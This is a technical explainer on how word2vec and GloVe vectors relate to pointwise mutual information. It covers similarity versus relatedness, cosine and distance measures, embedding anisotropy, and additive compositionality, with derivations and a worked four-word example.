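# How word vectors encode similarity, paraphrase and analogy, and whether other learned representations do the same

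## Word vectors and the co-occurrence statistics behind them

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred long, that a model learns for a word. Software that handles language needs to represent words as numbers, and spelling is a poor basis for doing so. As Allen points out in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022), the letters of "cat" and "feline" don't show that the words are close in meaning. Learned vectors are better because, when their numbers are treated as coordinates, words with similar meanings tend to lie near one another.

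The program word2vec, which learns vectors quickly from raw text, appeared in 2013. Unexpectedly, adding and subtracting its vectors gave meaningful results. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) reported in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" gives a point closer to "Paris" than to any other word, and that "Russia" plus "river" lands close to "Volga River". The model was trained only to predict which words occur near which, with no specific training on capitals or rivers. This training was self-supervised, meaning that the prediction task was made from the data itself, without human labels.

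Theorists have since tried to explain why training on a task like that leaves relations of meaning in the geometry of the vectors. The same question has come up for language models, image encoders and other systems that turn their inputs into vectors. Any answer has to start from what information training puts into the vectors. For word2vec, there is an exact result that describes this information in terms of how often words occur together.

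### Counting company

All these methods are based on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris set it out in 1954, but J. R. Firth's version from 1957 is the one people quote: "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". For example, a reader who has never met the word "oolong" but sees it beside "cup", "brew" and "leaves" will guess that it is a kind of tea.

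To count co-occurrences, we have to define which words occur together. This is usually done with a window that slides through the text one word at a time. The word in the middle is the target word, and the words within a fixed number of places on either side are its context words. Every word in the vocabulary is a target word at some positions of the window and a context word at others.

Older methods simply stored the counts, so that a word's vector listed how often each vocabulary word had turned up in its window. Such vectors are very long and mostly zeros, and common words swamp them. How often two words occur near "the" or "and" has a large effect on their measured similarity while revealing little about their meaning, as Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, observed. A better measure compares each count with what chance would produce. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI,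 does this:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)}$$

$p(w,c)$ is the share of all target–context pairs in the text with target $w$ and context $c$, while $p(w)$ is the share with target $w$ and $p(c)$ the share with context $c$. A PMI of zero means that the two words occur together exactly as often as they would by chance. A positive value means that they occur together more often than that, as one would expect of "Canada" and "snow", and a negative value means less often, as with "Canada" and "desert". A word's PMI vector lists its PMI with every context word, so it has one entry for each word in the vocabulary.

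Many pairs of words never occur together in a given corpus, and their PMI is minus infinity because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Linguists have often replaced all negative values with zero, which discards the evidence that two words occur together less often than chance. Recent theoretical work instead uses a bounded substitute, the difference between $p(w,c)$ and $p(w)p(c)$ divided by their average. Its values run from −2 to 2, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that it differs from PMI only by third-order terms when the values are small. For example, a pair that occurs together 1.8 times as often as chance has a PMI of 0.588 and a substitute value of 0.571.

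### Skip-gram with negative sampling

word2vec never builds a table of PMI values. Its best-known form, the skip-gram model, passes through the text and adjusts vectors as it goes. Each word has two vectors of $d$ numbers, one for its appearances as a target and one for its appearances as a context. Stacked up as rows, the target vectors form a matrix $W$ and the context vectors a matrix $C$. After training, most users keep $W$ and discard $C$.

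The original model predicted each context word with a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities by dividing by a sum over the whole vocabulary. That sum is slow to compute for the 692,000-word vocabulary of the 2013 experiments, so Mikolov and colleagues replaced the softmax with an easier task called negative sampling. For every real pair of target and context words in the text, the program pairs the same target with $k$ random context words, and the model learns to tell real pairs from random ones. They found $k$ between 5 and 20 useful for small datasets, and 2 to 5 enough for large ones.

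The model's score for a pair is the dot product $w\cdot c$: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. The logistic function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ then converts that score into a probability that the pair is real. For one observed pair, training increases

$$\log\sigma(w\cdot c) + k\,\mathbb{E}_{c'}\big[\log\sigma(-w\cdot c')\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{c'}$ is the average over randomly drawn context words $c'$. The first term rewards a high score for the real pair, the second a low score for random ones.

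Levy and Goldberg worked out what vectors this procedure produces in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014). If the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its optimal value regardless of the others, we can treat each pair $(w,c)$ separately.

Begin by collecting every term of the objective that involves that one pair. Write $\#(w,c)$ for the number of times the pair occurs in the text, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ for the counts of each word, and $|D|$ for the total number of pairs. The real pair contributes $\#(w,c)$ terms. The same pair also crops up by accident among the random draws: target $w$ occurs $\#(w)$ times, each time with $k$ draws, and each draw has a chance $\#(c)/|D|$ of being $c$. With $x$ short for $w\cdot c$, the part of the objective that depends on this pair is

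$$\ell(x) = \#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x) + k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x)$$

At the maximum the derivative is zero, which gives

$$\#(w,c)\,\sigma(-x) = k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\sigma(x)$$

Levy and Goldberg solve this as a quadratic in $e^x$. A shortcut is to notice that $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^x$, so that

$$e^x = \frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}\cdot\frac{1}{k}$$

The first fraction is the co-occurrence ratio $p(w,c)/(p(w)p(c))$, written in counts. Taking logarithms gives the result:

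$$w\cdot c = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

Suppose, for example, that a pair occurs 30 times where chance would give 10, and that $k$ is 5. The training data then contain the pair 30 times as a real example and about 50 times as a random one. The model's best estimate of the odds that the pair is real is therefore 30 to 50. The logarithm of those odds is about −0.51, which is log 3 (the PMI) minus log 5. Negative sampling thus estimates log odds, and adding log $k$ to them gives the PMI.

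The shift by $\log k$ is the same for every pair, and *What the Vec?* (Allen, Balažević and Hospedales, 2019) sets it aside as an artefact of the algorithm. How word2vec draws its random words matters slightly more. In practice it draws them in proportion to their frequency raised to the power ¾, so the $p(c)$ inside the PMI is a flattened version of the true frequency.

Negative sampling began as a way to save computing time, but it changed what the vectors encode. Allen notes that under the original softmax, the optimum would have been $w\cdot c=\log p(c\mid w)$, without the division by the context word's frequency that negative sampling adds.

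GloVe, the main rival to word2vec, dispenses with random draws and fits the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts directly, by least squares with weights that favour frequent pairs up to a cap. Its condition is

$$w\cdot c + b_w + b_c = \log \#(w,c)$$

where $b_w$ and $b_c$ are extra numbers, called biases, that the model learns for each word. If the biases absorb the logarithms of the two words' frequencies, plus a constant for the size of the corpus, what remains is PMI. Nothing in the objective forces them to, so GloVe's dot products can differ from PMI by an amount that depends on the target word and another that depends on the context word. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, lines up the softmax skip-gram, negative sampling and GloVe side by side and finds the same core in each: the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio, give or take terms that are constant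 along a row or a column.

Pennington and colleagues arrived at their objective from an example that is worth having in mind later. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam". For "gas" the ratio is 0.085. "Water", which goes with both, has a ratio of 1.36, and "fashion", which goes with neither, 0.96. So the ratio picks out the context words that separate ice from steam and leaves the rest near one. At word2vec's optimum, subtraction yields exactly this quantity, because the frequency of the context word and the $\log k$ both cancel:

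$$(w_{\text{ice}}-w_{\text{steam}})\cdot c = \log\frac{p(c\mid\text{ice})}{p(c\mid\text{steam})}$$

The difference between two word vectors, here ice minus steam, is called their offset. At the optimum, the offset encodes how the two words differ in which other words occur near them.

### Too few dimensions

All of this assumed that the dot products could vary freely, but in real models they can't. Levy and Goldberg trained on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so their PMI matrix had about 36 billion cells. With 500 dimensions, $W$ and $C$ together hold only about 190 million numbers. The rank of their product (the number of independent directions among its rows) is at most 500, whereas the PMI matrix of a large vocabulary typically has a rank above 100,000. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) write in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear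 Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* that the condition for reaching the PMI optimum is "always violated in practice".

Levy and Goldberg measured how far the objective's value for trained vectors fell short of its optimum. With one random draw per real pair, the shortfall was 31.4% at 100 dimensions, 29.4% at 500 and 7.4% at 1,000. With fifteen draws, it was 7.8% at 100 dimensions. These figures describe the objective as a whole, so they don't give the error in any single dot product. The errors are uneven because the objective penalises a mistake on a frequent pair more than the same mistake on a rare one.

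The same experiments suggest that vectors don't always get better as they approach the optimum of word2vec's objective. Levy and Goldberg also compressed a version of the PMI matrix with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the best low-rank approximation of a matrix when every cell counts equally. With $k$ set to 5 and 1,000 dimensions, the result missed the optimum by 95%. Yet its similarity scores had a correlation of 0.691 with human judgements on WordSim353, a standard list of word pairs, compared with 0.666 for word2vec's best setting. That gap is small and probably means little on its own, but a method that does so badly on the objective would be expected to score below word2vec if the objective alone determined how good the vectors are.

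So PMI is the target, and trained vectors are a compressed approximation to it. Freyaldenhoven makes the same distinction. His theorem is about the target, and he warns that its practical value depends on how good the low-rank approximation is. The target was approximately low-rank in his simulations, which is encouraging, though the simulated text came from a simple model of topics. Karkada and colleagues solve the separate problem of which approximation training converges to, for a close relative of word2vec.

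### What "relative geometry" means

Suppose that someone prints the vector for "king" and finds that its seventeenth number is large. It would be a mistake to read anything into that. The objective contains the vectors only through dot products between a row of $W$ and a row of $C$. Take any invertible matrix $M$ (one whose effect another matrix can undo), replace every target vector $w$ with $M^\top w$ and every context vector $c$ with $M^{-1}c$, and each dot product comes out as before:

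$$(M^\top w)\cdot(M^{-1}c) = w^\top M M^{-1} c = w\cdot c$$

The new vectors fit the text exactly as well as the old ones, though every coordinate may have changed. If coordinates have no meaning on their own, meaning must depend on the vectors' positions relative to one another. Three measures of these relative positions recur in the literature.

The Euclidean distance between vectors $u$ and $v$ is the ordinary straight-line distance $\lVert u-v\rVert$. Their cosine is

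$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed, whatever their lengths. Their offset is the vector $u-v$, which has a direction as well as a length.

Rotating the whole space preserves lengths, distances and angles, so every cosine stays the same. Offsets rotate with the space, so equal offsets remain equal. Rotation also preserves the Gram matrix, the table of all dot products within a set of vectors, which determines their arrangement up to rotations and reflections. Rotation therefore poses little problem, but it is not the only freedom in choosing the vectors.

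But $M$ can also stretch and skew the space. For example, the target vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0, and the distance between them is 2. If we triple the second coordinate of every target vector and divide the second coordinate of every context vector by three, every dot product between a target and a context stays the same. But the two target vectors become (1, 3) and (1, −3), with a cosine of −0.8 and a distance of 6.

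The linear map $M^\top$ preserves sums and equal differences. If $a-b=c-d$, then $M^\top a-M^\top b=M^\top c-M^\top d$, because a linear map sends the difference of two vectors to the difference of their images. The shared offset may change in length or direction, but both pairs still share it, so a parallelogram remains a parallelogram. This also holds for a linear projection, meaning here a linear map that reduces the number of dimensions. For this reason, Allen and colleagues expect additive patterns among PMI vectors to appear in short word vectors as well. The argument is exact for a least-squares version of the model but only approximate for word2vec, whose compression is not linear.

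| | Rotation | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Target–context dot products, with the matching change to $C$ | kept | kept |
| Sums and shared offsets | kept | kept |
| Euclidean distances | kept | can change |
| Cosines | kept | can change |

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) measured the size of this freedom in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*. For vectors of 300 numbers, their formula gives 45,149 independent ways of changing $W$ that alter cosines but not the training objective. Since the standard tests of word vectors rely on cosines, they argue, one method may beat another on such a test largely because of an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions. Levy and Goldberg had already run into a case of this. Their matrix compression yields a strength for each dimension. Assigning these strengths wholly to the word vectors gives the same product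 as dividing them evenly between words and contexts, but the even split worked much better on tests of meaning. They said they had no theoretical reason for it.

Cosines between trained vectors nonetheless agree with human judgement, so something besides the objective must be narrowing the choice of vectors. Researchers have narrowed it deliberately in several ways. Carrington and colleagues require the dimensions of the word vectors to be uncorrelated and equal in scale, which leaves only rotations. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) removes even rotations by fixing as many context vectors as there are dimensions. Karkada and colleagues use a single matrix for both word and context vectors. Because any change to $W$ then also changes $C$, only rotations and reflections preserve the dot products.

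If $W$ equals $C$, a word's dot product with itself is a squared length, which can't be negative, so the model can't represent a word that appears near itself less often than chance would predict. Allen and colleagues show that real PMI matrices typically have negative eigenvalues, which are the general form of this problem, and that the best least-squares fit then needs two different matrices. Karkada and colleagues still find that one matrix is enough for good performance on tests of meaning.

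### A four-word example

A language with four words is small enough to work through by hand. Its words, "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", serve as both targets and contexts, each with probability 0.25. The table below gives invented values of the co-occurrence ratio $p(i,j)/(p(i)\,p(j))$ for target $i$ and context $j$.

| Target | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
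| queen | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| man | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| woman | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The table has two built-in regularities. Royal words appear more often with other royal words, and ordinary words with other ordinary words. Among both royal and ordinary words, a word also appears more often with those of its own gender. For example, "king" has a ratio of 0.6 with "man" and 0.4 with "woman".

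The table describes a possible language only if each row yields probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of seeing context $j$ given target $i$ is the ratio times $p(j)$, and $p(j)$ is 0.25 for every context word. For "king" this gives 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 1. Every other row yields the same four numbers in a different order. The probabilities of all context words given that a word is present are called that word's induced distribution.

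Taking natural logarithms of the ratios turns each row into a PMI vector:

| PMI vector of | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.588 | 0.182 | −0.511 | −0.916 |
| queen | 0.182 | 0.588 | −0.916 | −0.511 |
| man | −0.511 | −0.916 | 0.588 | 0.182 |
| woman | −0.916 | −0.511 | 0.182 | 0.588 |

A four-dimensional skip-gram model with one random draw per real pair could match all sixteen of these values exactly, because log 1 is zero and four dimensions are always enough for a table with four rows.

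## Similarity and relatedness as closeness

Two words are related if they belong to a common situation or topic, like "coffee" and "cup", and similar if one could often replace the other, like "cup" and "mug". Both kinds of pair tend to have nearby vectors, so it isn't obvious which relation closeness measures.

Human ratings help tell similarity from relatedness. Raters for WordSim353 scored 353 word pairs from 0 to 10 for relatedness in general, while raters for the later SimLex-999 scored similarity alone. "Closet" and "clothes" get 8 out of 10 in WordSim353 but only about 2 in SimLex-999. In 2009 Agirre and colleagues divided WordSim353 into a similarity part and a relatedness part. To test a set of vectors, researchers rank the pairs by cosine and correlate that ranking with the human one. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means neither predicts the other.

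### Positive PMI and small divergence

Allen and colleagues give each relation its own statistic. Two words are related when their PMI is positive. Two words are similar when their induced distributions nearly match. The mismatch between the distributions of words $w$ and $v$ is their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(w\,\|\,v)=\sum_c p(c\mid w)\,\log\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c\mid v)}$$

The divergence is an average over the context words found near $w$. For each one, the logarithm compares how likely it is near $w$ with how likely it is near $v$. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. "Cup" and "mug" should have a small divergence, because "tea", "handle" and "drink" are about equally likely near both.

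Neither condition implies the other. "Lorry" and "truck" appear near much the same words, but few writers use both the British and American words in one sentence, so their PMI could well be low. Allen also distinguishes two kinds of relatedness. "Hot" and "dog" have a high PMI because they form a phrase, while "milk" and "cheese" belong to a theme and share many context words. Thematic relatedness, like similarity, depends on whole PMI vectors, and Allen suggests that separating the kinds may take sharper linguistic definitions and new test sets.

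The offset between two PMI vectors links the KL divergence to geometry. As with "ice" and "steam", the entries of the offset are the log ratios in the formula above. The KL divergence is the average of these entries, weighted by $p(c\mid w)$.

The weights matter a great deal, as the four-word language of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" shows. The offset between the PMI vectors of "king" and "queen" is (0.405, −0.405, 0.405, −0.405), which adds up to zero. Weighting the entries by the induced distribution of "king", which is 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, gives a divergence of 0.081. The same calculation for the other two words, with the distances and cosines between PMI vectors alongside, gives this table:

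| Pair | PMI | KL divergence | Euclidean distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king, queen | 0.182 | 0.081 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| king, man | −0.511 | 0.549 | 2.20 | −0.63 |
| king, woman | −0.916 | 0.630 | 2.34 | −0.85 |

All four measures rank the pairs in the same order, but this language is unusually uniform. In real languages, PMI vectors differ in length and words differ in frequency.

### What distance and cosine measure

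Users of word vectors usually compare words by distance or cosine, and rarely by KL divergence. Allen and colleagues ask whether the theory justifies using distance or cosine. They write that the Euclidean distance between two word vectors "shows no obvious meaning".

That verdict is perhaps a little harsh. When two distributions are close, a standard approximation gives

$$D(w\,\|\,v)\approx\tfrac12\sum_c p(c\mid w)\,\big(\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\mathrm{PMI}(v,c)\big)^2$$

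which is half of a squared Euclidean distance in which each context word counts in proportion to its probability. For "king" and "queen" it gives 0.082, against the exact 0.081. Ordinary Euclidean distance lacks these weights, so a context word that occurs a handful of times, and whose PMI is mostly noise, counts as much as a common one. Compression to a few hundred dimensions then distorts the distance further. So distance between word vectors has some connection to similarity, but a loose one.

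Cosine is only slightly easier to justify. Allen and colleagues find no direct interpretation for it but offer an indirect argument. Words that belong to a common theme have positive PMI with many of the same context words. The more of these associations two words share, the larger the common component of their PMI vectors and the smaller the angle between them. If compression roughly preserves that component, the angle between the word vectors is smaller too. This makes cosine plausible as a measure of shared associations, but it doesn't explain what a particular value, such as 0.6, means, and Allen still calls cosine a heuristic.

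In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) apply independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent axes, to trained word vectors. They find that people can often interpret the resulting axes. After normalisation, the cosine of two word vectors is a sum with one term for each axis, and they read each term as the meaning the two words share along that axis. On this reading, cosine is the total of many small similarities, which fits the argument about shared associations.

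Cosine and Euclidean distance can rank pairs of vectors differently only when the vectors differ in length. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) sets out the relation for vectors of length 1, where one minus the cosine equals half the squared Euclidean distance, so the two measures rank every pair identically. The PMI vectors of the four-word language all have the same length, which is why the last two columns of the table agree.

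### Target vectors and context vectors

Word2vec's training fits dot products between target vectors and context vectors, but users then compare target vectors with one another. This would be harmless if the target and context matrices were equal, but the best-fitting matrices can't be equal because real PMI matrices have negative eigenvalues.

To see the consequence, break the PMI matrix down into its eigenvectors, which are independent patterns across the vocabulary. Each has a strength, its eigenvalue. If $u_{ik}$ is the entry of word $i$ in pattern $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the strength of that pattern, then

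$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\sum_k \lambda_k\,u_{ik}\,u_{jk}$$

The best least-squares fit in $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ patterns whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Allen and colleagues give word $i$ the target coordinates $\sqrt{|\lambda_k|}\,u_{ik}$. Its context coordinates are the same, except that the sign flips wherever $\lambda_k$ is negative. The dot products are then

$$w_i\cdot c_j=\sum_k \lambda_k\,u_{ik}\,u_{jk}\qquad\qquad w_i\cdot w_j=\sum_k |\lambda_k|\,u_{ik}\,u_{jk}$$

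with both sums over the patterns kept. A target–context product approximates PMI. A target–target product reverses the sign of every contribution from a negative eigenvalue, so it misses PMI by twice that contribution. Averaging each word's target and context vectors sets those coordinates to zero and halves the discrepancy. This may be why averaged vectors, an old trick of practitioners, often do well.

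In the four-word language, for example, the PMI matrix has eigenvalues 2.197, 0.811, 0 and −0.657, and the eigenvector for the negative eigenvalue has the same entry for all four words. This component lowers every PMI value by 0.164, so every target–target product is 0.329 above the corresponding PMI value. For "king" and "queen", the product is 0.511 instead of 0.182. The cosines of "king" with "queen", "man" and "woman" become 0.56, −0.20 and −0.64, which are in the same order as the cosines for PMI vectors but have different values.

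Target–target products are still useful because comparing two target vectors is a milder form of comparing all the associations of two words. A dot product between two full PMI vectors weights pattern $k$ by $\lambda_k^2$, and one between two target vectors weights it by $|\lambda_k|$, neither of which is ever negative. Target–target comparisons should therefore track similarity, and target–context comparisons, which estimate a single PMI value, should track relatedness. Allen and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Asr, Zinkov and Jones that found this pattern in human ratings. For "house", the nearest target vectors include "mansion", "farmhouse" and "cottage", while the nearest context vectors include "barn", "estate" and "kitchen".

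### Two experiments that disagree

If the meaning is in the PMI vectors and linear projection preserves their sums and differences, a plain least-squares fit to PMI should give better vectors than word2vec's nonlinear objective. Allen and colleagues tested this with 500-dimensional vectors trained on text8, a sample of about 17 million words from Wikipedia. They scored relatedness and similarity by correlation with the two parts of WordSim353. They scored analogies by the share of correct answers to about 20,000 questions, such as "man is to king as woman is to what?"

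| Model, on text8 | Relatedness | Similarity | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | .628 | .703 | .283 |
| Least squares on PMI, $W=C$ | .721 | .786 | .411 |
| Least squares on PMI, $W$ and $C$ separate | .727 | .791 | .425 |

Least squares is clearly ahead on all three. Forcing the two matrices to be equal lowers the scores only slightly. In the paper's text, the tied model is described as slightly better, but in its figures it is slightly worse. Karkada and colleagues suggest why tying is harmless in small models. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, their bounded substitute for the PMI matrix had 4,795 eigenvalues that were zero or positive. A model with 200 dimensions can represent only a small fraction of the positive patterns.

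On the main comparison, however, Karkada and colleagues found the reverse. They trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia with 200 dimensions, and fitted several targets by least squares with a single matrix:

| Model, on 2 billion words | Analogy | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | .698 |
| Least squares on the bounded substitute | 66.3% | .683 |
| Least squares on PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% | .690 |
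| Least squares on PMI | 8.4% | .221 |

A fall to 8.4% is too large to be noise. Corpus size alone is a poor explanation, because more text makes PMI estimates more accurate, which should help a method that fits PMI. Tying the matrices can't be the cause either, because it reduced performance only slightly on text8.

The treatment of rare pairs is a better candidate. PMI heads towards minus infinity as a pair becomes rarer than chance predicts, and least squares penalises the square of each error. If a pair occurs a thousandth as often as chance predicts, its PMI is −6.9, so ignoring it adds about 48 to the squared error. Its bounded value is −2.0, so ignoring it adds only 4. With raw PMI, the fit therefore uses its few dimensions on words that rarely occur together, which Karkada and colleagues say is the problem. Their results support this. With the same corpus and fitting method, replacing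 negative PMI values with zero raises the analogy score from 8.4% to 50.6%, and using the bounded target raises it to 66.3%.

Allen and colleagues in effect had such a floor, because they gave the value −1 to every pair that never occurred, and the great majority of possible pairs never occur in a corpus of 17 million words. Corpus size may still matter indirectly. In 2 billion words, many of those pairs occur once or twice, which gives them strongly negative values that a rule for missing pairs would not affect. The word2vec baselines also differ. Allen and colleagues drew five random pairs for each real one and Karkada and colleagues drew one, so only the text8 model had its target shifted by $\log k$. Fitting the large corpus twice, with different values for the rarest pairs, would directly test the effect of those values. The text8 result supports a least-squares fit to PMI with its extreme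 values limited, not to PMI as defined.

### Opposites and multiple senses

"Hot" and "cold" both occur near "water", "weather" and "drink". Their induced distributions are alike, so their vectors are close even though the words are opposites. Raters for SimLex-999 gave "old" and "new", another pair of opposites, a similarity score below 2 out of 10.

The closeness of "hot" and "cold" is consistent with the KL definition, which treats words as similar when their contexts are interchangeable. Most sentences about hot water still make sense if the water is cold. The offset between the two vectors still reflects the contexts that separate the words, such as "ice" and "steam". But under this definition closeness expresses only similarity of use, which is a narrower claim, and anyone who searches for synonyms by cosine has to expect antonyms among the results.

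Words with several senses pose a different problem. word2vec learns one vector for "bank", whether the text is about rivers or money. The induced distribution of such a word is exactly a mixture:

$$p(c\mid \text{bank})=\alpha\,p(c\mid \text{bank}_{\text{river}})+(1-\alpha)\,p(c\mid \text{bank}_{\text{money}})$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of its occurrences that have the river sense. Suppose that the senses are equally common and that all context words are either river words or money words, in equal parts for "bank". Let 98% of the context words of "shore" be river words, and 98% of those of "lender" be money words. If the words within each group are equally likely, the divergence from "shore" to "bank" is 0.60, but from "shore" to "lender" it is 3.74. A mixture can thus be fairly close to two words that are very far from each other.

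### Asymmetry and the triangle inequality

The "bank" example relates to an older objection to treating similarity as distance. A distance must be the same in both directions, and it must obey the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C can't be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human judgements of similarity break both rules. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. Jamaica resembles Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba resembled the Soviet Union because of its politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union were hardly alike. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017) applied this criticism to word vectors in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*.

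KL divergence also breaks both rules, so it is not a distance in this sense. It is 0.60 from "shore" to "bank" but 1.27 from "bank" to "shore". The divergences from "shore" to "bank" and from "bank" to "lender" add up to 1.87, half the direct divergence of 3.74 from "shore" to "lender". The objection therefore doesn't count against defining similarity as a small divergence, though whether KL has the same asymmetries that people show is a separate question.

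The objection does count against the usual way of comparing trained vectors. Euclidean distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Cosine is symmetric too, and the angle behind it obeys the triangle inequality. PMI is also symmetric, but the conditional probability $p(c\mid w)$, which equals $p(c)$ times the exponential of the PMI, is not. "Dog" is far more likely to appear near "dachshund" than the reverse, because "dog" is more frequent.

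### The narrow cone and word frequency

Skip-gram vectors occupy a narrow cone rather than spreading out in all directions with a region for each topic. This kind of uneven spread is called anisotropy. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson (2017) trained 50-dimensional vectors on text8 and found that words of different frequencies all had a large positive dot product with the average vector. The context vectors pointed almost the opposite way. GloVe vectors, which are trained without random pairs, didn't show this pattern.

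Mimno and Thompson trace the cone to negative sampling. When training begins, all dot products are near zero, so the model gives every pair a probability of about ½ of being real. The $k$ random pairs together then have $k$ times the weight of the one real pair, and they push target and context vectors apart. As Mimno and Thompson raised $k$ from 1 to 15, the vectors aligned more closely with their average.

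The shift by $\log k$ in word2vec's optimum leads to the same conclusion. Subtracting a constant from every PMI value changes all entries equally, and the model can fit that change with one shared direction, along which all target vectors point one way and all context vectors the other. In the four-word language, with one random pair per real pair, the cosines of "king" with "queen", "man" and "woman" were 0.56, −0.20 and −0.64. With five random pairs, an exact fit that splits the strengths evenly gives 0.84, 0.57 and 0.40. All four target vectors then point in roughly the same direction, although the text is unchanged and the three words keep the same ranking by similarity to "king".

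A cosine of 0.5 may therefore indicate close similarity in one model and very little in another. The cone has less effect on how word pairs rank by cosine. When Mimno and Thompson subtracted the average vector from every word's vector, the correlation with SimLex-999 fell from 0.283 to 0.271, while the correlation with MEN, another set of rated pairs, rose from 0.556 to 0.575. The cone seems to come mostly from a component that all the vectors share and that barely affects the rankings.

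Word frequency can also disturb rankings. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) studied vectors that a language model computes for words in particular sentences. It examined pairs of uses with the same meaning, for which cosine should be high whatever the word. In a regression on 2,710 pairs, each doubling of a word's frequency was associated with a cosine about 0.01 lower. At that rate, cosine would be about 0.1 lower for a word a thousand times as frequent as another, which is enough to reorder many pairs. After controlling for frequency, a word's number of senses made no clear difference. The size of the effect may not carry over to word2vec vectors. For encoders that turn whole texts into vectors, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for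 a given encoder.

### Cosines that depend on an arbitrary scale

A more basic difficulty is that stretching the target vectors and shrinking the context vectors can leave every prediction unchanged. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) examines how this freedom affects cosines in recommender systems, where users and items take the place of targets and contexts. It compares two common penalties that keep a model from fitting noise.

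If the penalty applies to the product of the two matrices, each coordinate can be rescaled without changing the model's recommendations. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one choice of scale makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero, so each item resembles only itself. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, so its cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best ones for capturing meaning. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items that fell into five known clusters. Under the penalty on the product, the cosines between items showed the clusters very differently depending on the scale, even without extreme choices of scale.

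Bouhsine replies that the fault is in the training, not in cosine. He argues that if training holds every item vector at length 1, coordinates can no longer be stretched arbitrarily, because stretching one would change the lengths. His proof has a gap, since stretching one coordinate while shrinking another can leave a vector's length unchanged. For instance, if every item sits at (±0.71, ±0.71), some of these changes preserve all the lengths but still alter the cosines. This is unlikely with many items in varied positions, so his conclusion should hold in that case. He concedes that scaling vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already altered the angles.

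word2vec doesn't hold its vectors at length 1, so this defence doesn't cover it. Steck and colleagues' other suggestions include correcting for popularity before or during training, and they mention word2vec's flattened sampling of random words as a successful case. That correction changes the target of training, however, and leaves the scale free.

Training itself narrows the choice for word2vec. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $WC^\top$, a small step changes $W$ in proportion to $-GC$ and $C$ in proportion to $-G^\top W$. Such a step changes $W^\top W$ and $C^\top C$ by the same amount, so their difference keeps its starting value. That value is nearly zero because training starts from very small vectors, so the two matrices end up close to balanced. For a given set of dot products, only one balanced solution exists, up to rotation. Real training takes finite,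 noisy steps, so the balance is approximate. The balanced solution corresponds to the even split of strengths that did better in Levy and Goldberg's tests, and it helps explain why separate runs on the same text should give much the same cosines. It doesn't explain why the balanced cosines should agree with human ratings better than others would.

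## Paraphrase as a sum of vectors

Closeness relates a word to one other word, while adding vectors can relate it to several at once. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov and colleagues list the nearest neighbours of five sums. The nearest neighbour of "Czech" plus "currency" is "koruna", and that of "Vietnam" plus "capital" is "Hanoi". For "Russian" plus "river", it is "Moscow", with "Volga River" second. They call this property additive compositionality. Their brief explanation is that word vectors relate to the logarithms of context probabilities, so adding vectors amounts to multiplying probabilities. The product is high only for context words that both words make likely, so the sum works like a logical AND.

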